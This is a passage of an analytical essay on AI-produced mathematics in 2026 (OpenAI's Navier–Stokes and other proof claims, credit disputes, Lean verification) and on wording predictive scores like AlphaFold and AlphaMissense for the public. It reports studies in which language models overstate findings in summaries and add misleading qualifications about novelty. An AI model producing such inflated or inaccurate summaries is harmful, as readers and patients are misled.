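OpenAI announced a much bigger result on 20 May 2026. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because most points have four neighbours at that distance. A grid with carefully chosen spacing gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, which grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model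 disproved this, so for some fixed ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more than n^(1+ε) pairs.

Outside mathematicians read the proof and wrote a companion paper. Even Marcus (2026), who often criticises AI companies, called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five later papers by other researchers that the result had inspired, including a disproof of another well-known conjecture for the real numbers. These papers are good evidence that people understood the proof, and better evidence than a signature, because they use its ideas elsewhere.

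### Ten results with Lean proofs

The ten advances came from an early version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model. Finding them cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. People turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each. OpenAI took responsibility for correctness but did not claim human authorship, saying that would misrepresent who had done the work.

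Within days, mathematicians were complaining about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports two quite different complaints.

Steven Miller of Yeshiva University objected to the paper itself. One of the ten results improves the best limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Miller says its proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, which the paper presented as original. He calls this part of a systematic pattern that points to research misconduct.

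Another of the results shows that some groups are not "sofic", which roughly means that finite groups of permutations cannot closely approximate them. The key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit these in the paper. He mainly objected to the publicity, since the announcement had said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

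Most readers of that sentence would have concluded that the field was stuck, though OpenAI could argue that the earlier papers supplied tools rather than partial solutions. OpenAI later changed the wording. It told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

Lean couldn't have prevented either problem, because it doesn't record who first had an idea. But people had also prepared these manuscripts before release, and by Miller's account they missed a paper central to one of them. A specialist in sphere packing might well have recognised it. The case is therefore much stronger evidence for approval by someone who knows the particular literature than for approval by whoever is available at the company.

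### The Navier–Stokes announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The last term in the first equation, f, is an outside force, such as the push of a paddle stirring the fluid. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

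On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 working at once. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours and finished on 5 September. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's prices that the Navier–Stokes work cost $6 million to $10 million.

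Outside mathematicians had at most three days to examine the finished proof before the announcement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reported that OpenAI had described the proof on a press call without publishing it. OpenAI's post of the same date links to the paper and the Lean code, so the proof was probably public within hours.

Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the proof's Lean code compiled as expected, and that the community therefore seems to agree that the result is correct. But he said that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans", since it doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, found it very difficult to gain any understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano thinks the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

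The other difficulty concerns what OpenAI solved. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that the flow always stays smooth without an outside force, one for fluid filling all of space and one for a flow that repeats in space. The other two say that the flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI says its system proved both breakdown statements, using a fluid that starts at rest.

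AI proved that a smooth force can make a fluid blow up, but most headlines described the result less accurately. Without the force, a fluid at rest stays at rest, so this example can't show that an unforced flow blows up. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that the problem is solved as written, but that many experts picture it without the force, and it isn't clear that the proof can be extended to that case.

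OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In the days after the announcement, the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Under its long-standing rules, the institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The rules therefore do not allow an award before late 2028, even though Lean has checked the steps.

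### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for almost a year. They built on "forcing", a method from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that uses the outside force to make the equations break down. On 15 August 2026 they proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up in this way. Lean had confirmed the proof, but the AI-written explanation was barely readable, so they began rewriting it for other mathematicians.

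Buckmaster says rumours of this work reached OpenAI, which then concentrated on the same method. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. By his account, OpenAI replied that the model hadn't searched users' data, but didn't answer when he repeated the question about training. He also says OpenAI offered him authorship of a paper on the result but wanted to exclude Alpöge because of his employer.

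OpenAI agrees that rumours started the effort. It says that it heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and that it set its new model to work on all of those still open. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports a press briefing in which OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied using the pair's prompts, models or proof, and said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. The model's Navier–Stokes proof does follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations. But it says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

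The timing fits both accounts. Forcing was already in the published literature, so a strong model could have found it there. OpenAI could also have learned where to look from a rumour that forcing had worked, even if nobody there had seen any of the drafts. A referee could settle much of this with dated prompts and a record of the training data, but not from the proof alone.

Buckmaster posted his own results late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement. He told NPR that the company's rush to publish had forced him to release them before they were ready. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a broader worry about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If they decide they can't, the companies will lose some of the people best able to explain what the models have found.

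### The Fields medallists' letter and the advisory group

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies using these problems as a benchmark. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes them calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems were useful landmarks because solving one usually required a new idea, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it.

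According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a detailed summary of the letter by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, the medallists also say that hurried announcements leave too little time to write results up properly, draw out the new ideas and cite earlier work. They say this leads to serious problems of attribution and plagiarism.

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but not everyone agreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that ideas about understanding and valid proof have always changed. He cites computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which is thousands of pages long and too much for any individual to fully absorb.

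The comparison is fair up to a point, but people wrote the parts of that classification, and somebody could explain each part when it was new. Nobody has yet written such an explanation for the Navier–Stokes proof. The unit-distance proof suggests that such explanations may come fairly quickly, at least when the argument is short enough for people to read.

Ten days after the letter, OpenAI announced that it would work with an outside panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The panel has nine unpaid members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had first approached some of the members about an advisory board, and they and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) says that the members have signed nothing that restricts their public statements, apart from normal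 confidentiality. Hairer had signed the medallists' letter, while Timothy Gowers, another member, had publicly declined to.

The group can advise any AI company but has no power to decide anything. Its members can influence how OpenAI publishes a proof, but OpenAI said when it announced the group that they would not advise it on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. It restates the long-standing norm that authors should understand a paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it, but acknowledges that a person can now prompt a model to produce a proof without being able to do any of this. More than 600 people had replied to AGMAI's request for views, and a "clear plurality" supported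 its recommendations. A plurality may be less than half, and people who answer such a request probably have stronger opinions than most.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had a large release waiting. On 21 September it introduced the panel in a post titled *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, which said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The post didn't name the problems, so nobody could check the claim.

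On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts in a public GitHub repository. They form 372 families of related results, and the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These figures don't give a success rate, because OpenAI released only the results it considered significant. The share of these proofs that are wrong would be more useful, but nobody knows it yet.

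Some of the results are extraordinary if they hold up. One manuscript claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would settle how well any fast program can approximate the answers to many hard problems. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part is above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies that no zeros have a real part above 1/2, but nobody had proved such a bound for any fixed number below 1.

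OpenAI formalised only some of the proofs in Lean and warns that the others may contain errors. Whether a proof has been formalised matters more to a reader than the total number of proofs. A Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would be close to conclusive once somebody had checked that its formal statement matched the conjecture. Without formalisation, a manuscript is only a candidate proof. OpenAI's solution to Problem 2 of First Proof also looked right to the company at first. In the days after the release, mathematicians had not yet confirmed the claims about famous problems.

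News reports disagreed on what the advisory group, AGMAI, had done. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* calls the results "confirmed by" the group, which would lead a reader to think that nine eminent mathematicians had vouched for the proofs. International Business Times says the group has not endorsed them. This is much more likely to be right, since AGMAI describes its task as advising on the release.

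OpenAI followed some of the group's advice. It published summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used, and the number of problems attempted. It did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, and it did not name the model.

In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accuses OpenAI of ignoring the group's central request, to stop testing such problems on private models. The accusation is slightly unfair, because OpenAI had reported more than 100 of its solutions before the group made the request. In The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, which puts its membership at 752, the association also calls the release a demonstration of power and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company.

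### What a passing check leaves open

Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the announced one. Suppose the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes theorem had accidentally left out the condition that the outside force must stay smooth. The theorem would then be easy to prove. One could pick almost any flow u that satisfies ∇·u = 0 and reaches infinite speed at some time, pick a pressure p, and define the force as

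f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p.

This is the original equation rearranged, so u satisfies it automatically. The flow blows up because the force does, so the theorem would be worthless even though Lean would rightly accept the proof.

Nobody has reported a flaw of this kind in OpenAI's code, and with so many experts interested, somebody probably would have by now. But code can compile and still have such a flaw, so a person has to compare the formal statement and the definitions it uses with the Clay Institute's text. That is far less work than refereeing 166 pages, though it needs someone who knows both fluid equations and Lean. An obscure result among the 722 will attract fewer such readers.

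The argument in a paper can also differ from the one Lean checked, as with the extra derivative in the fluid-flow proof that Eigner and colleagues cite. The theorem may still be true, but a mathematician who learns the method from the paper will learn a slightly different version that Lean didn't check.

A company should compare the statements before any announcement, because the comparison is quick and a mistake would undo the whole claim. A specialist should also search for earlier work before the company calls a result new. If the company can't wait for that search, it can say that it doesn't know whether the result is new. Doing so would have avoided much of the trouble in October 2025 and some of the trouble in August 2026.

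Understanding a proof takes much longer, and waiting for it is a poor reason to hold back a correct proof, because mathematicians can't start simplifying an argument until they have it. The medallists and the Association for Human Mathematics would answer that the mistake came earlier, when companies turned the problems into a race. Reviewing a finished proof before release doesn't prevent that race.

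### Reporting how much the AI did

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) that mathematicians use standard levels to describe how autonomous the AI was in an AI-assisted result, and grade the result's novelty separately. Separate grades are sensible because an AI system can prove something trivial without help or something important with a person steering it. The researchers also suggested "human-AI interaction cards" to document the exchanges between the people and the system. The cards resemble the dialog report that Eigner and colleagues propose.

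OpenAI's announcements show why a grade needs a record behind it.

| Release | What people did | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof attempts | Suggested strategies to retry, asked for clearer proofs after expert feedback, passed drafts between two models and chose the best attempts | Clear transcripts of the prompts |
| Ten results | Prepared the manuscripts with the model | A breakdown of who wrote and cited what |
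| Navier–Stokes | Chose the problem after hearing rumours and scaled up the number of agents | An account of exactly what the rumours contained |
| 722 manuscripts | Gave nearly every problem to one agent in a single prompt, according to OpenAI, and chose which results to release | The prompts and access to the model |

The First Proof rules barred human help, so those attempts didn't count as autonomous solutions, however good the proofs were. OpenAI acknowledged that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. The Stack reports that OpenAI's researchers later found a prompting method that should need no human help, but had tested it on only one of the proofs.

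The description "one prompt, one agent" would earn the 722 manuscripts the highest grade for autonomy. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Without seeing a prompt, readers can't tell whether it contained a single sentence or a detailed plan of the proof.

Even a full set of prompts might omit important information that the researchers got elsewhere. A mathematician who hears that a rival has just solved a famous problem will work on it with more confidence, and a hint about the method may save months. An interaction card for the Navier–Stokes proof should therefore begin with what OpenAI's researchers heard on 1 September, before they entered any prompts.

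## How to word a predictive score in a public document

A proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, but in most other sciences a model attaches a number to each prediction, and whoever publishes the prediction has to put that number into words. Few of these numbers are the chance that the prediction is right, but public statements often treat them that way because they tend to run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

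### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold gives each position in a protein a confidence value called pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test". The test itself compares a predicted structure with a measured one. It measures the share of distances from a position to nearby atoms that the prediction got right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å), where 1 Å is about two-thirds of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The test score is the average of the four shares, so 80%, 92%, 97% and 99% would give 92.

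A pLDDT of 92 is AlphaFold's estimate of how well the predicted local distances would match a measured structure of the protein. It does not mean that the position has a 92% chance of being right. The AlphaFold database labels scores above 90 "very high", 70 to 90 "confident", 50 to 70 "low" and below 50 "very low".

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions with X-ray data from recently measured proteins. The last row of the table shows how much two crystal structures of the same protein differ.

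| pLDDT | Median error | Positions off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of one protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

About one in ten positions in the top band was off by more than 2 Å. An error that large might not matter to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins, but it could mislead a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket.

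Some of these errors don't count against pLDDT, because Terwilliger and colleagues calculated them after laying the whole predicted protein over the whole measured one. If AlphaFold gets both halves right but tilts one, positions in the tilted half will be far from where they should be even though their local distances are correct. When the team adjusted for such distortions, the errors shrank in every band.

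AlphaFold has a separate score, the predicted aligned error, for this problem. For each pair of positions, it estimates how many ångströms off the first would be if someone lined up the predicted and true structures at the second. If the values are low within each half and high between the halves, a user can trust the shape of each half but not the angle between them.

Side chains, the parts of a protein that a drug often touches, need another caution. At positions with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the predicted side chains differed from the published structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the X-ray data. The rate of clear contradiction was also 7% at positions named in the original papers, which often matter for the protein's function.

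About 86% of positions in the sample scored above 90, compared with 36% in the full set of human proteins, so the error rates for the lower bands are less certain. AlphaFold also made these predictions without the drugs, metal ions and other molecules that can change a protein's shape.

For complexes of several proteins, AlphaFold reports ipTM, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how accurately it has placed the proteins relative to each other. Users commonly treat values above 0.8 as reliable and values below 0.6 as probable failures. AlphaFold models whichever proteins the user submits together, so a high ipTM doesn't show that they meet in a cell. It also doesn't measure how tightly they bind.

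Specialists often have software that handles such differences, but readers of a press release have to rely on the wording. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, for example, the two main crystallography packages convert pLDDT into an estimated B-factor, the measure of uncertainty used in experimental files.

### AlphaMissense and the label "likely pathogenic"

A missense variant is a gene change that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. AlphaMissense, also from Google DeepMind, scores every possible missense variant in human proteins from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the variant is more likely to cause disease. *AlphaMissenseR* explains that the model builds on AlphaFold and learned partly from how common variants are in the population. How common a variant is gives a rough guide to its effect, since a variant that many healthy people carry probably doesn't cause a severe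 disease.

The developers label scores above 0.564 "likely pathogenic", scores below 0.34 "likely benign", and the rest "ambiguous". They chose the cut-offs to give 90% precision on ClinVar, a public database where laboratories report their variant classifications. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* reports that these cut-offs classify 32% of all possible missense variants as "likely pathogenic".

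Clinical geneticists were already using "likely pathogenic" to mean something else. Under the guidelines most laboratories follow, it means more than 90% certainty that a variant causes disease. To make this classification, geneticists combine several kinds of evidence, such as laboratory experiments and the pattern of disease in a family, and a computer prediction is only one of them. Doctors may base treatment on the classification.

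The two meanings often conflict. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* covers a cohort with 4,085 variants that geneticists had classified as uncertain. AlphaMissense labeled at least 1,763 of them pathogenic. A patient who looked up one of those variants could easily think the laboratory had missed something.

AlphaMissense is a good predictor on average. Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues (2023) compared it with 38 other predictors in *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact* and found that it agreed better with laboratory measurements than earlier predictors. But it can do badly on a particular gene. It classified as pathogenic 15 of 18 variants of the gene IRF6 that proved harmless in zebrafish experiments.

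*Making sense of missense* describes a more basic problem with the gene CPA1. Variants that weaken the protein's normal function generally don't cause disease, but AlphaMissense often classified them as pathogenic because they damage the protein. Even the 90% precision needs careful wording, because ClinVar's entries range from a single laboratory's report to an expert panel's review. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants* recommends describing such results as agreement with ClinVar, not as accuracy.

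ClinGen, a programme that sets standards for classifying variants, converts the scores into evidence of limited weight. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) set out its recommendations before AlphaMissense existed. The method measures how much a score in a given range raises or lowers the probability that a variant causes disease, and grades the evidence as supporting, moderate or strong.

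Bergquist and colleagues later extended the calibration to AlphaMissense. *A comprehensive framework for the interpretation of TTN missense variants*, which uses their cut-offs, reports that the model can provide strong evidence that a variant is harmful, but only at stricter thresholds than the developers'. ClinGen's calibration is also much stricter at the benign end, requiring a score of 0.099 or less for moderate evidence, while DeepMind calls any score below 0.34 "likely benign".

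On the point scale used with the clinical guidelines, strong evidence counts for 4 points, and a variant needs 6 to be classified as likely pathogenic. Even the highest AlphaMissense score therefore isn't enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic without other evidence.

The word "strong" can also mislead. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined patients' variants using four older predictors. With each predictor, the typical patient had one variant with strong computational evidence of harm. ClinVar had classifications for 54% to 72% of these variants, depending on the predictor. Only 12% to 29% of the classified variants were pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and most were uncertain or disputed. Some of the uncertain ones may turn out to be harmful, but a patient shouldn't read "strong evidence" as a diagnosis.

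### Stable crystals and highly ranked drugs

Materials scientists often judge a predicted crystal by its distance from the stability hull. This distance is the difference in energy, usually in electronvolts (eV) per atom, between the crystal and the most stable combination of other materials that the same atoms could form. It does not measure confidence in the prediction.

Suppose the pure elements A and B have zero energy and a known compound, AB, has an energy of −0.60 eV per atom. The atoms in a proposed new crystal, A₃B, could instead form AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each, for an average of −0.30 eV per atom. If A₃B has a calculated energy of −0.27 eV per atom, it lies 0.03 eV per atom above the hull and could release energy by breaking up into AB and A. At −0.32 eV per atom, it would be on the hull, and a database would list it as stable.

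"Stable" here means that the calculation found no lower-energy combination among the materials it included. If somebody later discovers a very stable A₂B, A₃B may be reclassified as unstable even though the material itself hasn't changed. The calculation usually assumes a temperature of absolute zero and doesn't show how to make the crystal. A small positive distance doesn't rule a material out, since diamond is about 0.02 eV per atom less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure. Li describes the candidates from GNoME, DeepMind's crystal model, as "stable with respect to the Materials Project", which is better than "stable" because it names the comparison.

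Drug-repurposing systems, such as TxGNN and the one run by the nonprofit Every Cure, score existing drugs against diseases they might treat. These systems can learn from known links between drugs, genes and diseases, so a high score may mean little more than that a drug resembles one doctors already use. The score does not establish a safe dose or a benefit to patients.

If a system ranks 4,000 drugs for a disease, 40 of them will be in the top 1% even if none of the 4,000 works. "In the top 1%" is accurate, but some readers will take it to mean a 99% chance of success. A public document should give the number of drugs ranked and how many of the highly ranked ones have worked in tests.

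### Why a score of 0.92 is not a 92% chance

The chance that a prediction is right also depends on how rare real cases are. Suppose a model screens 10,000 candidates, of which 1% work. It flags 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't.

| | Work | Don't work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flagged candidates, 80 work, or about 14%. The other 495 are a small share of all the candidates that fail, but so many candidates fail that even this small share outnumbers the 80 successes by about six to one.

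The model is still useful, because a laboratory that tests all 575 flagged candidates will find 80 that work, and it would have to test about 8,000 at random to find as many. The company could also truthfully advertise the model as 95% accurate, since it classifies 9,485 of the 10,000 candidates correctly, but a model that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate.

The general formula for the share of flagged candidates that work is

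sb / (sb + f(1 − b)),

where b is the share of all candidates that work, s is the share of working candidates that the model flags, and f is the share of failures that it flags. With s = 0.80 and f = 0.05, the result is 14% if b is 1%, 64% if b is 10%, and 94% if b is 50%. The model is the same in all three cases.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead when someone uses it on a different set of candidates. Suppose a company checks its model on equal numbers of working and failing compounds, and 92% of those with a score of 0.92 work. Their odds of working are 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. The company then screens a library in which only 1% of compounds work, so there are 99 failures for every success, compared with one in the test. The odds fall to 11.5 to 99, and a compound with a score of 0.92 has about a 10% chance of working. This calculation assumes that the compounds in the library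 otherwise resemble those in the test, which is an optimistic assumption.

A statement about how often a score proved right has to say what the score was tested on, because the rate depends on how many of the tested cases were harmful. By the figures in *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants*, an AlphaMissense score of at least 0.75 is about seven times as common among harmful variants of the breast-cancer gene BRCA1 as among harmless ones. If half of the variants in a group are harmful, 88% of those with such a score will be harmful. If only a tenth are harmful, 44% will be.

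### How readers understand words and numbers

Replacing the number with a phrase such as "very likely" doesn't solve the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. In 2009, Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities they thought IPCC sentences were meant to convey. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the official definitions were. Readers' estimates were closer to the definitions when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase, and a 2014 study in 24 countries found the same.

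Counts are easier to understand than percentages when base rates matter. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people solved problems like the screening example much more often when they read counts such as "80 of 575" than when they had to combine percentages. In experiments that van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, expressing uncertainty as a numerical range reduced readers' trust only slightly. None of these studies tested predictions from AI models, but there is no obvious reason why readers would find those easier to understand.

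Grammar also affects how people read a claim. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category that gives no quantity. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, worded each of 18 findings from psychology and medicine as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might". They showed these to 192 people without a graduate degree and 240 with one. Compared with most scientists, the laypeople thought the generics applied more widely and were more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still.

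A scientist who writes "compound K blocks the protein" may mean "in our experiment", while a reader takes it as a general fact about K. "K blocked the protein in one test-tube experiment" avoids the misunderstanding. The past tense is also wrong for an untested prediction, because no one has done the experiment yet. The subject should then be the model, as in "the model predicts that K blocks the protein".

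### AI summaries that broaden the result

AI summaries may not preserve careful wording. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of journal abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if the summary turned it into a generic claim, changed it from past to present tense, or made it a recommendation.

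One original text, for example, reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In LLaMA 3.3's version, the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, with no mention of the doses or the period.

Broad conclusions appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts. The share was 26 to 73 percentage points higher in summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Overall, telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, so a press office can't fix the problem by asking for accuracy.

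The count is rather strict, since it includes changing a statement that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats to one that it "does not", which would mislead few people. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with those that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is an overstatement because odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little more than twice the experts' rate.

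Researchers' own abstracts may be getting less cautious too. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging language in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after researchers began using language models, while assertive language stayed about the same. AI editing could explain the drop, but so could other changes in a fast-growing field.

More hedging does not necessarily improve the wording. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading AI systems whether 40 research questions were new. The questions came from newly accepted papers, which the systems couldn't see. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

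Most of the other answers described the question as open but mostly answered by earlier work. Of 43 claims that an earlier paper had nearly or fully answered one of these questions, 34 were wrong, so the qualifications that made the answers sound careful misled readers. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

### Li's paired claims

In June 2026, Li proposed that authors state what the evidence supports and, next to it, a stronger claim that it does not support. Li calls the second one the "paired non-claim".

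One of Li's examples is Google's Co-Scientist, a system of several AI agents that proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia. Li would say that, with expert guidance, the system proposed candidates and some of them acted against tumour cells in particular leukaemia cell lines. It would be too strong to say that Co-Scientist discovered new treatments, and Li would not claim that any of the candidates is a clinically validated therapy.

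Li breaks a claim into a hypothesis, its strength, the conditions under which it applies, and its status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". This helps because an author can often correct an exaggerated claim without adding "may". For example, the leukaemia claim becomes accurate once it names the cell lines, whereas "these drugs may treat leukaemia" omits them and still suggests that the claim is about patients.

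The non-claim is the best part of the proposal. Someone who reads that a model predicts K will block a protein in kidney scarring is likely to think of a treatment, even though the sentence doesn't mention one. Adding "nobody has shown that K helps patients" corrects that impression in seven words.

Authors choose their own non-claims, though, and could disclaim something that nobody would have believed. For example, "K does not cure all kidney disease" would satisfy the rule without giving readers any useful information. Authors should disclaim the strongest conclusion that a hurried reader would plausibly draw.

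Li leaves each field to decide how much evidence a claim needs, and most of the disagreement is about that. Li also includes a simulation in which better calibration reduces exaggerated claims, but its parameters are invented, and Li says it is not empirical evidence. The paper reports no experiment with readers.

Zyskind provides some indirect support for pairing a claim with a non-claim. One experiment used a similar structure, a fixed template that first stated whether the question was open and then explained what the closest earlier paper had left unanswered. When all six systems had the same papers to work from, the template raised the share of plain answers from 52% to 92%. Asking the models just to state their judgment first raised it only to 63%, because the rest of the answer often blurred the point again.

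This suggests that press offices would do better with a fixed form than with an instruction to be careful. It is weak evidence about the public because the study used AI models in place of human readers, and even the models' reactions to the corrected answers were mixed.

### A model statement

A database entry or caption has room for only a sentence or two. The examples below are invented, except for the 10% error rate for AlphaFold.

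| Score | Misleading | Better |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, pLDDT 92 | "This structure is 92% certain." | "AlphaFold's local confidence here is 92 out of 100. In one comparison with crystal structures, about 10% of positions scoring above 90 were off by more than 2 Å." |
| AlphaMissense, 0.93 | "This variant is likely pathogenic." | "AlphaMissense score 0.93. This is a computer prediction. The clinical classification is 'uncertain'." |
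| On the stability hull | "Scientists discover a stable new material." | "Calculations find this crystal stable compared with the materials in the Materials Project in March 2026. Nobody has made it." |
| Drug ranked 12th | "AI finds a new drug for the disease." | "The model ranked this drug 12th of 4,000 for the disease. Nobody has tested it in patients with the disease." |

A press release has room for a full statement. Suppose version 2.1 of a company's model gives compound K a score of 0.92, and the company announces:

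> **AI discovers kidney treatment with 92% confidence**
>
> Our AI has identified compound K as a breakthrough treatment for kidney scarring.

The company has not tested K. It has tested other compounds with similar scores, so it could have written:

> **AI model picks compound K for laboratory tests against a kidney-scarring protein**
>
> Version 2.1 of our screening model predicts that compound K blocks a protein involved in kidney scarring. K scored 0.92, the highest of 50,000 compounds. The score ranks compounds by how closely they resemble known blockers of the protein. It is not the probability that K works. To check the model, we ran test-tube experiments on 200 other compounds, picked at random from those that scored between 0.85 and 0.92. None were in the model's training data, and 28 (14%) blocked the protein. We have not yet tested K, and our results do not show that it blocks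 the protein, is safe, or helps patients.

The most informative number in the new version is 28 of 200, because readers can interpret it more easily than the score it replaces. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%. K has the highest score, so its chance may be somewhat better than that of the 200, but the experiment can't show by how much.

Many companies won't have such a test to report. They should write "we do not know how often compounds with this score block the protein" and leave the 0.92 out of the headline.

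## Whether disclosure keeps predictions from being taken for experimental results

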